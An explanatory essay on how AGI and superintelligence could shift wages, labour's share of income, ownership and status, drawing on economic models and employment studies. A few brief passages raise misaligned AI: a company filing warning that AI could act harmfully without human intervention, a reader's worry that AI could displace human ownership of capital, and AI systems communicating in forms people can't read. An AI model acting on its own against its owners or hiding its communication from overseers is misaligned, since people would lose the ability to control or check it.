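# How superintelligence could change who gains, who loses and what people strive for

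## What is being asked, and the stages from AGI to superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every field. No such system exists yet, but economists, philosophers and AI developers have argued for years about how one would change society. Much of the argument is about distribution. Machines that can do everything would make the world far richer overall, but that would not settle who would own the new wealth, who would govern, or what people would still find worth doing.

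The public dispute is mostly about money. In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told The Economist that money would not matter by 2036. He reasons that people want money for goods and services, and that robots will soon make more of both than anyone can consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In June, SpaceX's stock-market listing had made him the world's first trillionaire (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*). The investor Vinod Khosla replied that the forecast holds "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Michael Saylor, a software and bitcoin billionaire, also disagreed. He said necessities may become almost free, but people will go on wanting the bigger house and the private jet "because we're status-oriented animals" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear*).

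Money could matter more than it does now. Today the rich have trouble buying talent, because gifted people are rare, hard to recognise and often set on projects of their own. Anyone with enough computers could copy a gifted AI, so money would buy results more easily than ever. People without money would find that their talent, the only thing they had to sell, had lost its value.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people use "money" to mean four different things. Income is what a person receives in a year, and wealth is what that person owns. Power is the ability to make things happen through law, purchase or force, even when others object. Status is how highly other people rank someone. Musk's argument covers only the part of income that buys ordinary goods. Khosla was talking about power and Saylor about status, while the argument that money will matter more is about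 wealth as a way to gain power. Much of what each side predicted would be true in a country where everyone lives comfortably, a few families own the machines, elections change nothing and neighbours compete for beach houses.

### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do all or nearly all the work that people do. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gave the idea an exact form. Take a list of every kind of useful work, and for each kind, ω, let α(ω) be the amount of computation needed to replace one unit of human work. The quantity of that work done is then

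X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is human labour and Q is the computation assigned to the job. If no machine can do the work at all, α is infinite. AGI has arrived once α is finite for everything on the list. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, praised this economic definition for making a rigorous discussion possible.

The definition is about what machines can do. A person may still do a job that a machine could do, because the computation is worth more elsewhere. Knowing how to build AGI also doesn't mean having enough computers to run it. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers could match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, in a world of about eight billion people. The comparison is crude, since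 good software may need far fewer operations than a brain, or more, but it shows how large the gap could be.

Restrepo uses "superintelligence" only for AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. The broader definition given at the start covers any AI that far surpasses humans, however it comes about.

Capital is everything productive besides human work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. Data centres, robots, software and the money that buys them also count. The labour share is the fraction of total income paid as wages, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of capital. In a 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the labour share at roughly 60%, where it has stayed for a very long time. Whether it has fallen recently is disputed. Trammell cites a capital share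 of 44% in one broad measure of American business, above the historical range of 20 to 40%. Alex Imas, one of Patel's guests, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, pointed to work that finds no fall in the labour share when the accounting rules are held constant.

Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than they were before AGI, but the labour share goes to zero because income from computers grows without limit and wages do not. Workers eventually contribute almost nothing to the size of the economy.

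### Three stages

The terms AGI and superintelligence describe what machines can do. To work out who gains, it is more useful to define stages by what people are still needed for, and there are three.

In the transition years, AI does a growing share of the work, but people remain essential to some of it. Economists call that part bottleneck work, because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's candidates include producing energy, moving goods, advancing science and keeping order. While people are still needed for bottleneck work, better machines in other kinds of work tend to make their work more valuable.

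Full automation means that AI and robots can do all the work that people now do for pay. Trammell's version requires that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People may still work, possibly for high wages. For example, a human ballet company could still sell tickets. But producing the things people value would no longer depend on human work.

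Technological maturity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world that has reached nearly all the technology physically possible. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Full automation brings what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, where nobody needs people for paid work. In deep redundancy, people no longer need their own effort even for health, learning or amusement, because some technology does the job better. Most accounts expect superintelligence to take the world from the second stage to the third. A machine may outdo every mathematician years before any machine can repair a roof, so the stages will probably overlap.

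Someone can win in one stage and lose in the next because what is scarce changes. During the transition, the skills that machines still lack are scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, simulates several paths from an initial labour share of 66%. When automation advances by about 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year and total wages roughly keep pace. In the main AGI scenario, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In a faster scenario, they collapse after about three years. Restrepo's higher average wage applies to the end of a long process and may not hold in the years before it. A worker whose pay is rising early in the transition may therefore be earning the most that kind of work will ever pay.

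Under full automation, machinery is scarce and its owners receive the income, but this may not last. Natural resources now earn around 5% of the world's income, by Trammell's account, but their share would presumably approach 100% as the world neared technological maturity and filled up with solar panels and robot factories. An investor who sold land to buy AI shares could come out ahead for decades but eventually lose by the trade.

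### What most accounts take for granted

The usual forecasts rest on four assumptions, and their authors do not always state them.

The first is that AI does what its owners want. Developers do not treat this as settled. In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, warned investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

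Trammell concludes that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. That conclusion depends on shareholders' property rights surviving the largest economic upheaval in history. In a reply printed under the essay, a reader objects that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that AI systems will understand them before people do, and that the human share of ownership could dwindle to about nothing.

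Most accounts also assume several competing actors. Restrepo assumes a competitive market in which workers and computers each earn what they add to output. A single company or government that controlled every machine would not face this competitive pressure. Competition is a separate matter from ownership, though. Trammell notes that a state could own all the capital and still let AI-run firms compete.

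The final assumption is that human nature stays as it is. Saylor's prediction depends on humans continuing to care about status. Bostrom supposes that human nature becomes fully malleable at technological maturity, in which case people could change how much they want status or work. What people want might also change sooner and less deliberately, since culture shapes desires and AI would increasingly influence culture.

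The first assumption matters most, because if it is false, arguments about tax and inheritance become mostly irrelevant. If only the last one is false, the conclusions about ownership can still hold, but those about ambition and boredom have to be worked out again.

### Earlier versions of the question

The English economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery would benefit every class. He expected goods to become cheaper and, because human wants had no obvious limit, demand for labour to hold up. In 1821, he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*. There he retracted this view as it applied to workers, writing that replacing human labour with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". He explained that he had wrongly assumed that whenever a society's net income (profits and rents) rose, its gross income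 (everything produced, including what supports the workers) must rise too.

Ricardo's example shows how the money available for wages can fall while a capitalist stays just as rich. A capitalist with £20,000 spends £13,000 of it each year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. By the end of that year the workers have produced a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so the capitalist is exactly as rich as before and takes the same £2,000 profit. But that leaves only £5,500 to employ people the following year, less than half the previous £13,000.

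In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior conceded that machinery could lower the general level of wages, but only in two cases. One was Ricardo's, in which workers build machines when they would otherwise have made goods for workers. In the other, the machine consumes goods that workers would have consumed, and more of them than it produces. The second case is still relevant because data centres and people both need land and energy.

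John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written at the start of the Depression, forecast that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years and that people would need to work very little. In a passage reprinted by the research site For Work / Against Work, Keynes suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, partly to share out the remaining work, because "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented". The forecast was plausible at the time, since the full-time working week in the United States had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Nearly a hundred years later, incomes have grown about as much as Keynes expected, but the working week is still far longer than fifteen hours. The desire to outdo other people, which Keynes himself distinguished from needs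 that can be satisfied, may be part of the explanation.

Bostrom wrote a book on each half of the modern question. *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what happens if AI development goes wrong. *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that it goes right and that people use the technology well, which leaves the problem of what human life is then for.

### How to argue about a distant future

Economic models are the most exact tool available. A model such as Restrepo's shows what follows from its premises, so a critic has to say which premise is wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's premise that every bottleneck is eventually automated. It argues that somebody must check what the machines have done, and that human checking is slow and expensive and will become the main bottleneck. No model can settle by itself whether the premise is true. Models of this kind also tend to leave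 out politics, as Imas admitted to Patel about his own work with Trammell. Imas added that economists lack basic data on how demand would respond and have a bad record as forecasters. He prefers to start by supposing that the labour share has fallen to zero, then work backwards to ask what must have caused it and which measurements would give early warning.

History offers useful examples, but many can mislead. Imas used Ricardo as one example. Most of the jobs of Ricardo's day did disappear, yet in 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is higher than in any period except around 2000. Spending moved to services, and workers followed. Automatic switching replaced telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and they found other work, usually at lower pay. All of this happened while people were still needed somewhere. Trammell told Patel that in one sense nothing has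 ever been completely automated, because about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour when the whole supply chain is counted. The record of past automation is therefore decent evidence about the transition years but weak evidence about later stages. For those stages, history is more useful for showing how people behave when they own everything or have nothing they must do.

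Trammell also warns that forecasts of spending can miss goods nobody has imagined yet. An economist in Mongolia in 1400, asked what people would buy once machines made everything cheap, might have reasoned that they would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend the rest on singers. Instead, people went on to spend their money on new goods that nobody in 1400 could have listed.

Small present-day cases can test individual steps in the argument. In one experiment Imas described, people bid real money for an art print and offered much more when a person had made it than when an AI had. When they heard that there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its premium, while the price of the AI print did not change. This suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with one artist. The experiment is good evidence that such a preference exists, but weaker evidence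 about people who will have grown up with machines that paint better than anyone alive.

Late 2026 is part of the transition years. AI already solves some problems that humans can't, as Ortutay notes, while employment is near its record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months before, and interpreted its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI build better AI. In November the company sold shares worth $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The buyers are betting that the shares will still be worth something if the plan works, or that they can sell them first.

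## Who gains and loses while people are still needed

Machines can usually do some of the tasks in a job long before they can do the whole job. A radiologist reads X-rays but also talks to patients, works with other doctors and manages staff. If software reads the X-rays instead, the radiologist's pay will depend on how hard the remaining tasks are and how many other people could do them.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates this with two kinds of American clerk. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine record-keeping that computers were about to take over. By 2018, accounting clerks' wages had risen by 39% and their number had fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages had fallen by 13% and their number had grown by 175%. The 39% is a rise in real hourly pay, according to MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of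 labor*.

Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, the easy parts of the job. The difficult reconciliations and problem-solving remained, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. In warehouses, scanners and stock software took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and stocking. Many more people could do that work, and the newcomers held wages down. Online shopping also increased demand for warehouse workers, so easier entry can't explain all of the growth in jobs. But higher demand alone should have raised wages, and they fell.

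The two cases fit a wider pattern. Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured expertise by how specialised the words describing each task were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, a statistical measure of spread, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. Occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to lose both pay and jobs, as the usual account of automation predicts.

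We can't easily tell who will lose just from knowing which jobs AI can partly do. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skill for an editorial assistant, so software that does it can help the professor and hurt the assistant. The order in which tasks are automated also matters. Amazon's first systems automated the thinking in warehouse jobs. Its robots are now taking over the physical work, which could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

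Autor and Thompson expect new occupations to keep appearing, as web design and data science did, but point out that the new work usually goes to people other than those who lost their jobs. For example, displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

### The telephone operators

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how automating a common job affected both the workers who held it and the next generation. In 1920, many young American women worked as telephone operators, connecting calls by hand. Over the next twenty years, AT&T, the country's largest employer, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches across more than half of the network.

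A city's subscribers usually changed to dial telephones all at once, but similar cities changed years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. This let Feigenbaum and Gross compare women in cities that had switched with similar women in cities that had not. They used online family trees to follow individuals from one census to the next, because many women had changed their surnames when they married.

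After a city installed automatic telephone switches, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80%. The women who already had the job suffered most. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than operators in cities without the new switches. Among the former operators of all ages who still worked, roughly one in ten had moved to a lower-paying job.

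Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of significantly lower wages. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Depression had cut demand. The lower pay that Imas mentioned to Patel affected some of the women who lost their jobs, but not the next generation.

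The case is encouraging for young people and discouraging for people in mid-career, but it concerns only one occupation, which provided about 2% of jobs for young, white, American-born women. Young women who might once have become operators could become typists instead, because no machine was taking over typing at the same time. AI could affect call centres, bookkeeping and secretarial work all at once, which would leave the next generation with fewer other jobs to take.

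### What has happened to jobs since ChatGPT

This time, the young seem to be losing out first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

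They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it mainly to help them do the work themselves.

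One possible explanation is that AI is good at what people learn from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while older staff also have know-how that nobody has written down. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for education. The gap remains, though, when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

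Public data give a similar but less certain result. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared young workers with older ones in exposed and other jobs. The young fell behind by about 16% in administrative records running to the end of 2025, and by about 12% in a national household survey running to September 2026. Weighting the survey differently reduced the 12% to about 2%. Meng and Chen also found gaps about as large as the 16% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, when language models could not have been responsible. In those recessions older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, which does not seem to have happened this time.

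Job advertisements are another reason for doubt. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet showing that, in occupations highly exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior posts have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

Researchers in Norway looked for the same effect and did not find it. They had records of every employer and employee from 2015 to March 2025. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe. NTNU's *AI is not displacing young job seekers* reports that three methods showed only a slight decline among young workers in exposed jobs, too small to distinguish from chance. The data end before the latest widening of the American gap. Meng and Chen report that Humlum and Vestergaard found no extra decline among early-career workers in Danish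 workplaces that had adopted AI. An American study of firms that adopted AI did find slower junior hiring.

Young Americans probably now find it harder to get office jobs that are exposed to AI, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The effect is also small nationally. Economists at the Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank, calculated that if every lost job of this kind had left somebody unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

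### The messy middle

Job losses that look small nationally can be severe locally. Molly Kinder, in *the messy middle*, estimates that the United States lost roughly 8 million factory jobs over about three decades, while the rest of the economy added more than five times as many. Living standards rose nationally, but many factory towns suffered lasting unemployment, addiction and family breakdown.

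Kinder expects something similar for office workers. AI could do much of the work of analysts and junior lawyers during the "messy middle", the period between today's mostly intact labour market and a world where machines do everything. A law firm might keep its partners, who would earn more than ever, and stop hiring the associates who would have replaced them. This period could last for decades, because so much work is physical and unpredictable. An airport needs people to load bags, push wheelchairs, calm passengers and unblock toilets, and Kinder doubts that most of those jobs will disappear within ten years.

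The fall in income could be steep. Kinder met a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his early sixties who used to earn about $200,000 a year and now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber. Driverless taxis threaten that job too. AI did not cause his layoff, but Kinder sees his case as a preview. Retraining as a plumber would not work for everyone, either. Plumbers earn good money partly because they are scarce, and they would not stay scarce if large numbers of former consultants joined the trade.

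Care workers may have better protection. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that people who pay for a nurse, teacher or childcare worker are partly paying for a person's attention. Some customers would still want a person even if a machine could do every task.

Kinder presents all this as a forecast. Cheaper legal work might attract so many new clients that firms need more lawyers, and Kinder accepts that similar effects have occurred in other industries.

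Patel drew a harsher possibility from the essay, in which AI displaces many people before it creates enough new wealth to compensate them. Suppose an AI system costs $95,000 a year to run and replaces a programmer paid $100,000. The employer saves only $5,000, which would replace little of the programmer's lost salary. If the system cost $1,000, the $99,000 saved would replace nearly all of it. Trammell told Patel that the harsher outcome is possible but unlikely to last, because technology that could automate so many jobs would probably also make the economy grow fast.

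Even if there is enough money, it may not reach the people who lost out. Governments would struggle to tell who had lost a job to AI, and voters on ordinary wages might not accept $200,000 cheques for former software engineers. Imas thinks gradual losses could be worse politically than a sudden shock. If unemployment quickly rose by two or three percentage points, it would be a national emergency, but if people quietly moved into worse jobs, there might be no response.

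### Why wages could rise and then collapse

The economists' models give a reason to be wary even if wages rise. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh rank all tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a certain point on the list, and that point keeps moving up. The economy needs every task, and having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

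Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. K is the amount of capital and L the number of workers, in units chosen so that one unit of capital does as much as one worker. Capital spreads out over the automated tasks and workers over the rest. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as

K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ)

The inequality means that workers must be scarcer in their tasks than machines are in theirs. In an economy with ten units of capital per worker, if machines can do half of all tasks, the two sides of the inequality are 20 and 2, so labour is very scarce and well paid. If machines can do nine-tenths of tasks, the two sides are about 11 and 10. At ten-elevenths they are equal, and a worker earns no more than a machine that could do the same job.

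Each step of automation pushes wages up by making production more efficient, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, where each worker's labor is worth less. The downward effect is weak at first and grows. Going from 50% to 51% automation puts about 2% more workers into each remaining task, while going from 90% to 91% puts in 11% more.

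Korinek and Suh calculate one case with this much capital and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, back to where they would have been with no automation. By then the economy produces eleven times as much.

That example keeps the amount of capital fixed, but profitable automation encourages people to build more machines, which keeps labour scarce for longer. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. In one scenario, AI rapidly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up. This is close to Kinder's messy middle. If machines eventually learn every task, investment can no longer raise wages by keeping labour scarce, and what people could still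 earn depends on other things.

Shortages of land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse, because they limit how much useful capital anyone can build. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where such resources earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even though automation is gradual and never complete. Average wages can also mislead, because when the model lets workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns more and more while most people's labour loses its value.

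Korinek and Suh took their two timelines for full automation, five and twenty years, from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. They also assumed that workers can move between tasks without retraining or delay, so the timings are not forecasts.

### How quickly organisations change

The model also assumes that firms use a machine as soon as it can do a task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

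Programming is a good place to look for such delays because AI already writes code well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the firm did not undo a larger share of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at later stages. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep up, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

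AT&T had similar trouble with its switchboards. According to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, the company took nearly a century to automate them because almost everything else it did depended on the operators. The business and the technology had to adapt to each other first, and even then automatic switches paid off only in larger markets.

AT&T could automate slowly because it had few serious rivals. Today a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, and older competitors may have to follow or close. Delay also protects current employees more than graduates looking for work, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without the difficult work of reorganising a department.

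### Expected effects by group

The first column of effects is based on the evidence so far, or on reasoning from the models where there is none. The second column assumes that people keep control of AI and that property rights survive.

| Group | While people are still needed | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff and founders | Large gains, because their skills are scarce and many own shares in their companies | Salaries fall once AI does the research; those who kept their shares stay rich |
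| Shareholders | Gains, especially for owners of computing power while it is in short supply | Most income goes to owners, though computing earns only ordinary returns once there is plenty of it |
| Senior professionals | Mostly stable or better off, because AI takes junior tasks and experience still counts | Their expertise loses its scarcity, so savings matter more than skill |
| New graduates | Fewer ways in, because firms can cut entry-level hiring first | No career ladder to climb, so they depend on inheritance or public support |
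| Manual and care workers | Demand holds up, but former office workers may compete for the jobs and lower the pay | Robots take most manual work; care keeps some value where people want a human |
| Home owners | Mixed, because land is scarce but prices may fall where well-paid office workers lose their incomes | Owners of good land gain; buildings lose value because machines can put up new ones cheaply |
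| Officials | Fairly secure, because law and custom reserve many decisions for people, though tax revenue falls if high earners lose their jobs | Societies may choose to keep human judges and lawmakers; their real influence depends on who controls the machines |

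## What human work would be paid after full automation

Once machines can do every paid job, workers lose the scarcity that supported their wages during the transition. They could still earn something, because running the machines also costs money. Their pay depends on whether anything besides computing is scarce, and on how much buyers care that a human did the work.

### The value of the computing a worker saves

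Besides AGI, Restrepo's model assumes that the world's computing capacity keeps growing without limit. For physical work, capacity also includes the energy the machines use.

All work other than bottleneck work is supplementary. The economy can keep growing even if the amount of supplementary work stays fixed, and the price of that work does not rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. People would be sorry to have less of them, but the economy would keep growing.

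Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until it was worth automating.

A small example shows how automation affects wages. Suppose an economy makes only sheds, and each shed takes an hour of design and an hour of building. At first, machines can do only the design. If computing is plentiful, the number of sheds depends entirely on the number of builders, and a builder can earn almost a shed per hour. Then machines learn to build. They need one unit of computing to do an hour's worth of design and three to do an hour's worth of building, so a shed takes four units. An hour of human building now saves three units, enough to make three-quarters of a shed. That becomes the hourly wage, because an employer asked to pay more would use a machine instead.

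With 100 builders and 1,000 units of computing an hour, this economy makes 325 sheds an hour, and the builders together earn 75 of them. If computing increases to 10,000 units an hour, output rises to 2,575 sheds an hour, but the builders still earn 75.

Restrepo shows that any economy in which machines do some of every kind of work ends up in the same form:

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Y is total output, Q is computing capacity, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing needed to replace one of those people in the task of theirs that is hardest for a machine. A is the output from one more unit of computing, which is a quarter of a shed in the example. The wage for skill s is A × CEU(s).

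Before full automation, more computers can make each worker more valuable, because the economy needs both. This formula for full automation adds workers and computers together, so more computers don't raise wages.

Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it pays even less than A × CEU(s), too little for automation to be worthwhile. If potters earned more than it cost to run a machine potter, someone would run the machine instead.

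How suddenly wages reach these levels depends on what limits automation. If the software exists but computing is scarce, firms automate the last of a worker's tasks only when the wage has risen to the cost of the computing, so the wage doesn't fall suddenly. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for the software, the wage drops as soon as the software arrives, as it did for the shed builders.

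### Why comparative advantage does not make wages grow with the economy

Economists often answer fears about automation with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one thing is not available for another. A surgeon who types fast may still hire a typist. In the same way, a person who does a job frees computing for something else, so that person's work is worth paying for. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* compares human workers to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

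Comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides split the gains from trade. When one trading partner is big enough to make everything itself, its own costs set the prices. A vast machine economy would therefore pay people what it costs a machine to do the same work, however rich that economy became.

Better technology could still raise wages. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, and its discoveries make both people and machines more productive. If computing grows at a rate g, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, technology eventually grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. With β equal to 2 and computing growing by 20% a year, the economy would grow by 30% a year and wages by 10%. Because wages would grow more slowly than the economy, workers' share of income would fall toward zero even as they got richer.

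Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they would be without AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much in total outside the zone. In the shed economy, 100 designers and 100 builders without machines would make 100 sheds an hour. After full automation, their combined wages would still be worth 100 sheds an hour. But this minimum applies only to the total, so one group can lose while another gains. It is also based on what people could produce with no computing at all, which may be well below what they earn during the transition.

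### How soon labour's share would fall

Suppose the world has 5 billion workers, and replacing each of them takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the lower of the two figures for a human brain given earlier. Replacing all of them then takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations per second. If the world's computing capacity equals that amount, workers receive half of all income. If capacity is a hundred times larger, they receive about 1%. Total output is then about fifty times higher, but the wage is the same.

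Restrepo's figure for the world's present computing capacity, 10²¹ operations per second, is based on 2023 data and is far out of date. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a July 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. This was roughly 27% of the world's AI computing, which implies a total of about 44 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total would be about 9 × 10²². Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a lower figure, the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, but at recent growth rates capacity would rise from that level to 44 million in about a year.

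*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table compares that rate with a slower one, starting from 9 × 10²² in mid-2026. It assumes AI can do all work by the time capacity reaches these levels.

| Computing capacity, in operations per second | Labour share | Total output (first case = 100) | Years away, if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | Years away, if capacity doubles every two years |
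|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 100 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 1% | 5,050 | 12 | 32 |

At the faster rate, labour's share falls from half to almost nothing in five years. If replacing a worker took 10¹⁸ operations per second, the higher figure for a brain, labour would still have half of all income at the capacity in the bottom row.

Growth could slow well before then. A capacity of 5 × 10²⁵ equals about 25 billion H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use nearly as much power as the world now gets from all energy sources. To reach that capacity, engineers would need far more efficient chips, far more energy, or both.

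Counting computing operations can also understate progress. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing grew 2.6-fold. In Restrepo's model, software that halves the computing needed for every job also doubles what each unit of computing produces, so wages stay the same. But each worker's wage buys half as much computing, and labour's share of income falls sooner. If the software improves at only one kind of job, pay for that job falls.

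### How wages could fall below subsistence

In Restrepo's model, wages hold steady because doubling the computers eventually doubles output, but this requires that nothing else runs short. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy will eventually run short, and that human wages could then fall below the cost of staying alive. It puts the chance of wages falling that low at about one in three before 2045 and two in three within a hundred years. These probabilities are one author's guesses rather than the output of a model.

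For example, suppose output is proportional to R^0.9 × W^0.1, where R is computing and labour added together, as in Restrepo's formula, and W is a fixed amount of land. Landowners then receive a tenth of all income. R is about fifty times larger in the second row of the table than in the first. With land included and the same technology, the wage falls by about a third between the two rows instead of staying the same.

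Better technology can make up for the shortage of land, and Epoch AI thinks it plausibly will for many years, but it can't do so forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, each additional machine lowers wages a little further.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labor became scarcer. Machines remove that protection because they can be run for the cost of their energy and upkeep, which may be much less than a person needs to live. They also compete with people for land, so food becomes expensive if a field is worth more as a site for computers. Comparative advantage only means that a person is worth hiring at some wage, which could be too low to buy food.

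Restrepo accepts that the argument about an AI-free zone fails if land or another limited resource matters, since the zone would have to bid for it against everyone else. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise. But workers who own no land could still be worse off, because rents could rise while wages fall.

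Wages could also fall short because human workers may hinder production. In the model, an hour of human work perfectly replaces the same work by a machine. Patel suggested that future firms may organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Trammell agreed that adding a person could slow production or lower the quality of the product. Hiring someone, even for free, might then save an employer no computing.

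People with enough other income could live well even if their wages were very low. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse while most people become much better off, partly through income from investments. Whether most people receive such income depends on who owns the machines.

### The case for human services

Restrepo's ceiling on wages also assumes that enough computing can make up for the absence of a human. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that patients would insist on a person. If some do, no amount of computing can replace their human therapists, and the ceiling no longer applies to those therapists' pay.

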